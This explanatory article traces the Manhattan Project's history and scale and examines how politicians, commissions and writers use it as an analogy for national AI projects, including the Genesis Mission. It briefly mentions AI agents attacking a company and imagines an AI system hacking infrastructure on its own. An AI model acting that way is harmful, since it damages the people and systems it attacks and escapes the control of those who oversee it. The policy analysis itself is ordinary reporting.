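# Wartime mobilisation as a framing for AI risk policy

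## What was wartime mobilisation, and how is it compared with AI?

In a wartime mobilisation, a government redirects a large share of a country's money, labour, industry and science to one urgent goal. The Second World War is the usual example, and its best-known mobilisation effort is the Manhattan Project, a secret United States programme with British and Canadian partners that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Politicians, researchers and campaigners now compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with that project. Some conclude that a government should build advanced AI before a rival does, some that it should spend on a similar scale to make AI safe, and some that it should treat the bomb project as a warning.

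In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, and the word also refers to research on that problem. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems.

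People who want to build the most advanced AI first usually have in mind a national project, in which one government directs or takes over its development. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates how large such a project could be, without recommending or predicting one. Spending on the original Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), or about $122 billion at today's GDP, and Epoch's analysts estimated how much computing power that money would buy.

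*Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also draws on this history, using wartime science as a model for AI safety research. It criticises the field's funders for waiting for applications, whereas the organisers of American science in 1940 had money and authority and recruited senior people themselves.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, warned against loose use of the phrase "Manhattan Project" in the Federation of American Scientists' 2013 *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, which was not about AI. People had by then called for Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Wellerstein searched Google's collection of digitised books and found that the phrase was rare during the Cold War and increasingly common after the Soviet Union fell. He objected that people using it this way meant little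 more than "a big government investment". The actual project shut Congress out, cost five times its planners' estimate, and changed its aim from deterring a German bomb to destroying Japanese cities.

### From the Einstein letter to the first test

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. This process, soon named fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Such a chain reaction could in principle drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would get the bomb first. He and Albert Einstein wrote a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, urging the government to support uranium research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, took it to the White House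 on 11 October.

Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, describes a much slower start than popular retellings, which tend to jump from here to the bomb. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and it first met on 21 October 1939. Its first recommendations led the government to spend $6,000 in February 1940. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who later built the first reactor, thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Most of the early work took place in university laboratories with money from private foundations. Wellerstein, in an overview also titled *The Manhattan Project*, puts the government's total spending on fission research between 1939 and 1941 at around $15 million, which is as much as the Army spent every six days in 1944.

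Vannevar Bush, the head of the Carnegie Institution, a private research body in Washington, wanted better evidence before he would back anything larger, so he asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the programme. Its panel reported in May 1941 that a bomb was possible, but at an indeterminate date and certainly not before 1945. A second review in July looked at the engineering, and the reviewers could not promise any immediate application.

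Meanwhile, a British scientific committee code-named MAUD had reached a different conclusion. Drawing on calculations by the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, it estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion. (Uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, is the form that can sustain the necessary reaction.) The committee thought that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. The estimate swayed the Americans, but as Wellerstein points out, Frisch and Peierls had underestimated the amount of uranium needed, and German scientists had predicted it more accurately.

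The MAUD findings also met an obstacle in Briggs, who put the British reports in his safe and did not show them to his own Uranium Committee. *Industrializing a small field* emphasises this and the role of Mark Oliphant, the physicist who flew over from Britain in the summer of 1941 and pressed the case on American scientists in person. It draws the lesson for AI safety that a good analysis can go unread until somebody promotes it. Oliphant did win over several of the people who mattered. But by Gosling's account, the American science liaison office in London also forwarded a draft to Bush in July, so Briggs delayed the Uranium Committee more than he delayed the government.

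Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but to stop short of production. A third Academy review, finished a month before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, broadly confirmed the British view, but estimated the uranium-235 required at anywhere between two and 100 kilograms. Roosevelt replied on 19 January 1942, when the country was at war, with a handwritten "OK" and advice that Bush keep the papers in his own safe.

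The project that followed is the standard example of a crash programme, a publicly funded effort that accepts waste and parallel attempts to reach one technical goal quickly. By May 1942 Bush's scientists had four candidate methods for making bomb material. Three would separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and the fourth would use a reactor to make plutonium, a new element that also fissions. The committee in charge could not tell which would work, so it recommended pushing all four towards full production at once. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, Roosevelt told the Army on 17 June to take responsibility for construction, and on 13 August the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District. In September the Army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had just overseen building the Pentagon.

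In November 1942, Groves and his advisers dropped the centrifuge method and moved the other three directly to full-scale plants, skipping the pilot stage in which engineers normally find faults. On 1 December, Groves instructed the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium works. A day later, Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which showed that the underlying process worked. Roosevelt approved the whole programme on 28 December.

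The plants ran badly at first and then well enough. In July 1945 the United States successfully tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, and in August it dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. Japan surrendered days later. In January 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants.

Wellerstein reserves the name "Manhattan Project" for the weapons-production programme that began in late 1942. The distinction matters because comparisons with AI draw on both that programme and the research before it. The forum post's lesson about recruitment comes from 1940 and 1941, when scientists were still trying to find out whether a bomb was feasible. People who cite the project as proof that governments can build things fast are referring to the years after 1942, when the goal was fixed and most of the work was engineering.

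### How large the bomb project was

Histories put the cost of the Manhattan Project at either $2 billion or $2.2 billion in the money of the time. The difference comes from the end date used, since the monthly accounts in Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World*, show spending of about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the project's peak-year share at 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. It dates that peak to 1946, which looks like a mistake. Hewlett and Anderson's figures show spending of $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946, and the 0.4% fits 1944, when US GDP was about $220 billion.

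The size of the workforce is harder to state in one number, because workers left constantly. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944 in a once-secret personnel report; Statista gives almost 130,000 for the same month. At the construction site for the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, a fifth of the labour force turned over every month, some because of illness, family trouble or the living conditions. The project made about 610,000 hires in all. Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 of them came before the war ended, which would be about one American in 250, though some people may have been hired more than once.

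Few of the Manhattan Project's workers were scientists, and most of its money went on factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending by site to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium plants in Tennessee, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford cost $390 million. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's physicists designed the bomb, cost $74 million, or about 4% of the total. It was the cheapest of the major sites, yet its image of a few brilliant people on a remote plateau influences much of the talk about a Manhattan Project for AI.

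The B-29 bomber, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb, cost more than the bomb itself, at about $3 billion to develop and produce. The United States spent around $300 billion on the war, and the bomb accounted for less than 1% of that.

### The economy around it

"Mobilisation" properly refers to the other 99%. Defence spending reached about 40% of US GDP in 1945, according to History News Network's *Infographic of the Week*. A narrower count, which the Federation of American Scientists took from the Congressional Research Service, gives 35.8%. It covers military operations but excludes veterans' benefits, interest on war debt and aid to allies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* compares the war with later federal programmes and finds none that matches it. Spending on Korea, Vietnam and the wars after 2001 was small by comparison.

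Even with that much money, the government could not simply buy what it wanted, because the factories were busy making other things. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board, which decided what industry could produce and who received scarce materials such as steel, copper and aluminium. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and made tanks, trucks and aircraft engines for the rest of the war. The government rationed petrol, tyres, sugar and meat, and it extended income tax to tens of millions of people who had never paid it.

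A call for a "wartime-scale" response to AI can mean a programme the size of the Manhattan Project, at 0.4% of GDP, or a full war mobilisation, at 40%. The first is large but leaves ordinary life alone, while under the second households cannot buy new cars. The Manhattan Project nevertheless depended on the wider mobilisation. Its director, Leslie Groves, could take scarce labour and materials because a system of wartime priorities already existed, and one of his first acts was to obtain a higher rating within it. The project's Oak Ridge site alone used about 1% of the country's electricity. A government that wanted to repeat the project in peacetime would have to secure the resources without such a system.

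The United States also mobilised its scientists. In June 1940, Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create a National Defense Research Committee. A year later, its successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), let Bush report directly to the president. He recruited the heads of leading institutions, including James Conant of Harvard, Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Frank Jewett of Bell Labs, who brought in scientists they knew. The OSRD mostly placed contracts with universities and companies, so researchers could stay where they were. Its early priorities included radar, anti-submarine warfare, the atomic bomb and the proximity fuze, which detonates a shell when it comes near its target. The Army took over most of the bomb work in 1942, once the main task was building plants.

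### What made it possible

In 2009 the Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project with the Apollo moon programme because some policymakers wanted a similar push on energy. Its researchers were doubtful because they thought the earlier programmes had depended on circumstances that energy research lacked. Their reasons apply to most calls for a new Manhattan Project.

The most obvious of these circumstances was the war itself. Congress had declared it, and officials could take public support for granted. The government treated that support as consent to everything the war required, including the bomb project, which the public did not know existed. Bush had told Roosevelt that defending the project's budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank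 cheque, although, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, they knew almost nothing about what it was for.

The Manhattan Project had a single customer. The government ordered the bomb, paid for it and used it, so the bomb did not have to find buyers or compete on price. The project also had a defined goal, a working bomb in time for the current war, and Groves judged every decision by that standard. After the war, the workforce and monthly spending fell quickly. Energy policy, by contrast, had several conflicting goals, and private firms and households would have to buy whatever it produced. President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s the "moral equivalent of war", but federal spending on energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the share spent on the bomb.

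Wellerstein adds that hardly anyone was in a position to say no, a condition that admirers of the project mention less often. Bush informed Roosevelt, who approved the programme apparently without consulting anyone else. A more orderly government, with more departments involved, would quite possibly have delayed the bomb or rejected it. The concentration of authority that made the project fast is also what Wellerstein objects to in his essay against imitating it, so people who admire the project and people who fear a repeat are often responding to the same feature.

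### How a historical analogy works in a policy argument

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) describes how people reason from a past event to a present one. If two events are alike in one respect, the reasoner infers that they may also be alike in another. Khong writes this as AX:BX::AY:BY. Events A and B share feature X, and A also had feature Y, so the reasoner concludes that B will have Y too, although nobody has yet seen it in B.

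His opening case is a meeting on 21 July 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's advisers debated whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball argued against it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, replied, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" In Lodge's analogy, the Western powers had been passive in the face of aggression (X) at Munich in 1938 (A), and a world war had followed (Y). They were about to be passive again over Vietnam (B), so another world war threatened. The argument's persuasive force lies entirely in that final prediction, which was the only step nobody could check.

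Khong concludes from interviews and declassified documents that officials use analogies to think as well as to argue. He therefore disagrees with the sceptic who would say that Lodge had already made up his mind and used Munich as decoration. According to *Analogies at War*, analogies help officials diagnose the situation, judge the stakes, find a remedy and predict whether it will succeed, among other things. Officials who accept an analogy tend to accept all of these judgements together, before examining any of them separately. Sorting by these functions clearly distinguishes the three uses of the wartime comparison for AI.

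| | Build AI first | Make AI safe | Take a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A contest for a decisive technology | An urgent technical problem that too few people are working on | A small group making, in secret, decisions that affect everyone |
| Stakes | A rival gets there first | Loss of control | A dangerous technology with no plan for living with it |
| Remedy | A national project | A crash programme of alignment research | Public deliberation before the building starts |
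| Chance of success | The bomb took three years | Recruitment and money produced results once before | Poor, if secrecy again replaces scrutiny |

Each column starts from something that happened between 1939 and 1945, but they differ in the feature, Khong's X, that the speaker carries over to AI. Which choice is right depends on facts about AI, so more detail about the bomb won't settle it.

The bottom row deserves the most suspicion, because everyone now knows that the Manhattan Project succeeded. One success is weak evidence about the odds of the next attempt, and this one was far from assured. In the autumn of 1942, DuPont's managers told Groves that plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945 at best, and that even this was unlikely. The project finished three bombs by the summer of 1945, and Wellerstein thinks that a delay of a few months could easily have meant none before the war ended.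 If that had happened, "Manhattan Project" might now be a common name for an expensive gamble that produced its weapon too late.

Officials need not give up analogies despite these problems, and they probably could not. *Another Munich crisis?*, in The Strategist, observes that people rely on history most in a crisis, when they have little else to go on. Khong's examples include an analogy that served its user well. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy rejected an air strike partly because it looked to him like Pearl Harbor in reverse, with the United States as the surprise attacker. He chose a naval blockade, which worked. The comparison made him more careful, and Wellerstein hopes the memory of the bomb project will do the same for people who want another such project.

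Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught working officials how to use history, proposed a modest method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes its purpose as slowing the rush from remembering a past case to acting on it. Before anyone proposes a remedy, the staff write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they presume. They then list the similarities and differences between the present case and the past one. The presumptions are often the most revealing part. In 1942, an honest list of them would have included the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead in the race for the atomic bomb.

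## Who has called for a Manhattan Project to build AI, and what followed?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known prediction of a national AI project in June 2024. *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, forecasts that the US government will take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He presents this as a description of what will happen, whether anyone likes it or not. But most of the chapter argues that the government should step in, and his forecast relies on officials being persuaded by those arguments.

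### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore groups superintelligence with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet, and finds it absurd that a start-up should control it. He thinks a chief executive with such a system might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and military discipline have long restrained armed force, but the AI companies' own governance arrangements, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested".

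Aschenbrenner also argues that companies cannot keep the technology secret. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He thinks that keeping the weights from Chinese intelligence would take government vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physically guarded data centres. He regards this as almost sufficient reason for a government project, because a lead is worthless if a rival can steal the model.

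He also argues that competition pushes companies to skip safety precautions, while a country with a secure lead could give up some of that lead, for instance by delaying a training run for three months when the safety measurements look ambiguous. He doubts that regulators could make such decisions in a year when the situation changes every week. Only a government, he adds, could bring in allies, or offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own projects, as the United States did with civilian nuclear technology after the war.

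All of this could be true without any government acting on it. Aschenbrenner argues that one will, citing the American response to covid. Few American officials took the disease seriously in early March 2020, but in the weeks that followed Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He also cites the slow start of uranium research after Einstein's letter. He expects the response to AI to be just as late and clumsy, and then enormous. But in both of his examples the government eventually acted. President Carter's underfunded energy drive of the 1970s would have given his prediction less support.

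Aschenbrenner forecasts that some frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own, would help to convince scientists and officials. The mood in Washington would turn sombre "somewhere around 26/27 or so", and the project would be under way by "late 26/27/28", with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and a computing cluster costing a trillion dollars. He imagines the companies merging more or less voluntarily and working under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon, and later selling civilian products of their own. He doesn't think the government would need to nationalise them.

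As of late November 2026, this forecast has not come true, but it still could. The national security agencies have moved closer to AI development. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* likened to the Manhattan Project. But rival companies still develop the most advanced models and have not merged into a national effort. In November, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, was still trying to persuade the American left to demand that the government seize the companies. He wants this partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state, and he fears something close to the partnership that Aschenbrenner predicts.

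There is still time for the national project Aschenbrenner described. Almost three and a half years passed between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's approval of the full bomb programme, and the same interval from June 2024 ends in November 2027. A more serious problem than timing is his assumption that the best AI would stay in the hands of the few who own the most computing power. *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the very best models remain proprietary but suggests that capable AI may be turning out cheap and widespread anyway. If so, concentrating computing power gives a country less of an advantage, and there is less reason to build a guarded national project around it.

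### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) explicitly called for such a project. Congress created the 12-member panel in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The members voted unanimously for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations. The first of the ten they considered most important is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

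The Commission proposed two measures. Congress would authorise and fund broad multi-year contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give a "DX rating" to the goods that AI developers need. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which gives the government priority for industrial supplies, a supplier must fill DX-rated orders before all others. The DX rating is the modern counterpart of the priority rating that Groves obtained, so the Commission's comparison has a practical basis.

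*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC chapter that contains the proposal, gives only thin evidence that China was running a Manhattan Project for AGI. It reports that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, that the United States and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success". It also describes China's long tradition of state technology programmes, including Project 596, which produced its atomic bomb in 1964, but that history shows only that China can run such a project.

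The journalist Garrison Lovely raised this objection on the day of publication, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for support and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the recommendations. He argued that commissioners with good evidence would presumably have included it, though he did not claim to know that China was not racing. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan did set the goal of leading the world by 2030, but its industry target of about $190 billion suggested ordinary economic growth rather than a bid for superintelligence.

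Lovely also noticed that the commissioners defined AGI in two different ways in the same sentence, as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The project's director, unlike Groves, would therefore not know which of the two to build.

The recommendation had no legal force, since the Commission's mandate is to investigate and report. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the panel also offered no specific funding plan. In February 2025, Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China. But the proposal required more than a desire to compete. Congress would have had to appropriate money for an undefined machine because of a rivalry that the report had not documented.

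By March 2026 researchers at the Commission were emphasising industrial competition instead. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) keeps the 2024 definition of AGI in its list of key concepts, but it focuses on how Chinese companies use openly available models across manufacturing. This gives them industrial data that improves the next round of systems. American restrictions on the chips used for training may not stop this, because open models need less computing power to deploy. A crash programme to reach AGI first would also do little to stop it.

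### "Manhattan Project 2"

Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, made the comparison during his first tour of the national laboratories. Grover (2025) reported for the *NM Political Report* that in Albuquerque on 25 February 2025 he spoke of "a second Manhattan Project coming", meaning the fast pace of AI itself. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* quotes him three days later at Oak Ridge, one of the original project's sites, as saying it was critical that the United States win "this race", as it had the first time.

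In Albuquerque, the new Manhattan Project was something private companies were already doing. At Oak Ridge it had become a national contest, and Wright planned for his department to promote nuclear energy there, mainly to power AI. The event that day was a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories spent the day trying out leading AI models on research problems. Wright announced no new budget or programme at the event.

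His department has its own reasons to like the comparison. It inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, and the project is probably the best episode from their history for a secretary to cite if he wants Congress to value them.

### The Genesis Mission

Nine months later, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he called for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", a comparison that did not mention scale.

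Trump gave the Department of Energy the job of building an American Science and Security Platform. This is a shared computer system through which researchers can use the government's supercomputers, its scientific datasets and AI models trained on them. The plan includes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, which would test hypotheses and run parts of the research process. It also includes laboratories where AI directs robotic equipment. The order has a timetable, which in calendar dates comes to this:

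| Due | Task for the Department of Energy |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges in science and technology |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing resources available from government and industry |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the national laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments |
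| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on progress, and every year after that |

The challenges cover fields such as fusion, critical minerals, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, complained in an interview about people who miss this. In FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*, he describes the mission as "AI for something — for science, for engineering". The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up other research, so it does not answer the Commission's call for a programme to build AGI.

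The order launching the Genesis Mission committed no funding, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. Several of its tasks are "subject to available appropriations", so officials can spend only what Congress has voted. The department started with money it already had for fiscal year 2026. It announced $320 million of investments in December 2025 and offered another $293 million to research teams in March.

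By April officials were saying openly that this was not enough. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, could not put a figure on the total but said it was "a bigger number than you can see". The White House had just asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office, to pay for AI supercomputers. In the same budget it proposed a 13% cut to the department's Office of Science, which funds much of the research that the mission is supposed to accelerate.

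At a summit in Washington on 22 July, the administration announced that other agencies would join the programme with "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments", according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of this money was not yet available. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, which had not yet begun. The National Science Foundation promised more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million to prepare datasets.

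The Energy Department showed the platform in a pre-recorded video at the same summit, a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that some attendees were impressed and others slightly let down. The developers were proudest of a single log-in that lets a user at any partner institution reach the models and datasets. Sharing a computer system between government laboratories is difficult, but the order had called for a capability that worked on at least one scientific challenge, and a recorded video does not establish that.

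The most tangible product so far is a large set of research grants. The department chose 278 projects in July, and in October it added 12 larger ones worth $159 million in total. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* gives a first-year total of 297. One team will build a simulated copy of an experimental fusion device so that its operators can plan the next pulse faster. Another will use AI to find molecules that separate rare-earth metals. The department used a new term when it announced these awards, promising discoveries "with Super Intelligence (SI)", but the projects are the sort of applied machine learning that the order described a year earlier.

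By late November 2026, both chambers of Congress had rejected the $1.2 billion request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices. The department was running on a stopgap budget that expires on 11 December, and Gil said, "We are limited by funding." Companies had pledged $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models.

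### Why a takeover may never come

Aschenbrenner could reply that all this is the slow beginning he predicted. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, had argued in July 2024 that the takeover need not happen. He accepted Aschenbrenner's main premises that investment in AI would grow enormously and produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military competition. But he denied that these premises imply a Manhattan Project.

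Tabarrok offers electricity as a counterexample. It spread quickly and gave great power to the countries that had it, and no modern army can fight without it. Yet private companies developed it and still supply most of it, and the same is largely true of steel, explosives and computing. Governments did not need to own these industries because they could keep the secrets at the end of the production process. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Tabarrok considers nuclear weapons the exception because the government oversees an unusually large part of the supply chain and is the only customer.

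The question is then how much work it takes to turn a general AI model to military use. If it takes a lot, AI is an input like electricity, and the armed forces can buy it on the open market and guard only what they build with it. If a model can carry out almost any task on command, it is much closer to a finished weapon, and Tabarrok concedes that governments would then fight to control it. He supports the first view with Aschenbrenner's own evidence that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of a set of real software problems, while Devin, a product that added planning and tools to a model, solved 14% to 23%.

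Those numbers are out of date, since developers now train into the models much of what Devin added from outside. That brings AI somewhat closer to being a finished weapon. Theft is also a harder problem for Tabarrok than secrecy, because model weights, unlike a power station, can be copied, and a thief who copied the weights of a model good at hacking might be able to use it the same day.

His account, however, has described the past two years better than Aschenbrenner's. Government scientists on the Genesis platform choose among AI models through a gateway, without waiting for procurement. When the administration fell out with Anthropic, a leading AI company, over a Department of Defense dispute in February 2026, it banned the company's technology across the government. The ban seriously hurt Anthropic, but in the way that losing any large customer can, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan would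 have brought the company's researchers into the government's own project.

### Money, powers and organisation

Of the three official uses of the comparison, only Trump's order led to spending and a lasting organisation. The mission has a director, a consortium of about 70 outside organisations and well over a dozen participating agencies. Companies join by agreement, and the order does not let the Energy Department direct their work or claim scarce chips ahead of other buyers. The Commission's proposed DX rating would have let the department claim chips first, but Trump did not include it.

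The $5 billion from federal agencies and $2.5 billion from companies, spread over more than one year, total about 6% of the $122 billion that the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost at the same share of today's GDP. The Senate's draft figure for the Energy Department is less than 0.5% of that $122 billion. Small initial funding proves little, since Roosevelt's Uranium Committee began with $6,000. But that committee was already investigating whether a bomb was possible, whereas more money for the Genesis Mission would buy more AI for science.

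The comparison may also have brought in little of the money. McKenzie describes the platform as an expansion of plans in the administration's AI action plan, and the department paid for its first year largely from funds that Congress had appropriated anyway. In *AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project*, a column that ran in Arabic in October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze finds the White House's choice of model odd because the bomb project opened an era of large government-funded science, and he regards the Trump administration as strongly opposed to that system.

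The $1.2 billion request was the clearest test of whether the Manhattan Project comparison could persuade Congress. The wartime Congress funded the bomb with almost no questions, but Gil's department had to defend the request in the ordinary way. Lawmakers turned it down despite months of demonstrations and technical briefings from Gil.

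## How closely does AI development resemble the Manhattan Project?

How accurate the comparison is depends on which features one compares. Congress's rejection of the $1.2 billion request does not settle the question, because lawmakers can fund or reject a request whether or not the analogy behind it is accurate. A difference matters only if a policy depends on it, so the right-hand column below gives the policy question that each feature affects.

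| Feature | Manhattan Project | Advanced AI in late 2026 | Policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and command | The government paid and the Army ran it | Companies pay and decide, and the government reviews some releases | Would a national project need a takeover? |
| Goal | A working bomb in time for the current war | AGI, which has no agreed definition | Could Congress fund it and check progress? |
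| Science | Physicists had settled the essentials by 1942 | Methods work, but no theory explains intelligence | Would more money bring faster progress? |
| Secrecy | Congress and the public did not know, but Soviet spies did | Companies sell the products and guard the weights | Could a secret project keep its lead? |
| Physical bottlenecks | Every bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium | Training needs scarce chips and power, but copying is cheap | Can export controls contain it? |
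| Users | One government | Businesses and the public | Does controlling the builder control the harm? |
| Sign of success | An explosion | Experts disagree | Could anyone tell who had won a race? |
| Independent action | None | AI agents have attacked another company | Is it enough to keep AI in the right hands? |

### Who pays and who commands

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a 2026 column about OpenAI's chief executive, points out that the US government started and oversaw the bomb project, while private companies started, funded and carried out AI development. The column adds that no government oversaw these companies, which is no longer quite true. The executive branch has reviewed new models before release since June 2026, and according to Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* it used "a heavy hand" with two of them, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

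But reviewing a finished product is a much smaller role than ordering and paying for it. In a March exchange that SoylentNews reposted, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's government contracts would oblige it to give the Department of Defense access to an AGI. She said no and added, "We control which models we deploy."

Adam Tooze is more troubled by the financing. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) quotes his Financial Times column of 2 October, in which he blames "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" for today's world-threatening technologies. In his account, AI came out of the same commercial world as search engines and advertising algorithms, after research budgets had moved from the public to the private sector. Technology companies first paid for it with their own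 cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive.

The differences between the two matter most to people who want to slow AI down. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Roosevelt could have ended it with an order. According to Mint, when the editor of Vanity Fair asked Altman whether he would press a button that made every AI company pause, Altman replied that they would "need things like antitrust exemptions" before discussing it.

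Nuclear weapons did become a business later. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. But the government was their only customer, and it owned the weapons. To gain the same position in AI, a government would have to take control from the companies and their investors.

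There have been some moves toward public control of AI, though none comes close to Groves's authority over the bomb. The Department of Defense threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make businesses accept government contracts. Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely. OpenAI has reportedly considered reserving 5% of its shares for the public, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund, according to Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*.

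### What the builders knew

The most systematic comparison is *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), by the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina. It lists five conditions that the bomb project had and AI lacked: settled science, a narrowly defined problem, a rare concentration of experts, enormous funding and the fear of a Nazi bomb.

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in modern money. The claim that only a wealthy state could fund a scientific project on that scale, and probably only in wartime, is now the most outdated part of the comparison. OpenAI alone plans to spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030.

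Their point about science has held up better. They argue that the Manhattan Project needed very little new nuclear physics because physicists had done the hard part decades earlier. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, agrees that the essentials were in place by the summer of 1942 and that most of the remaining work was engineering and chemistry. The one big surprise was that the plutonium bomb needed implosion, a new technique in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides. Even then, the Los Alamos scientists could state exactly what they had to achieve.

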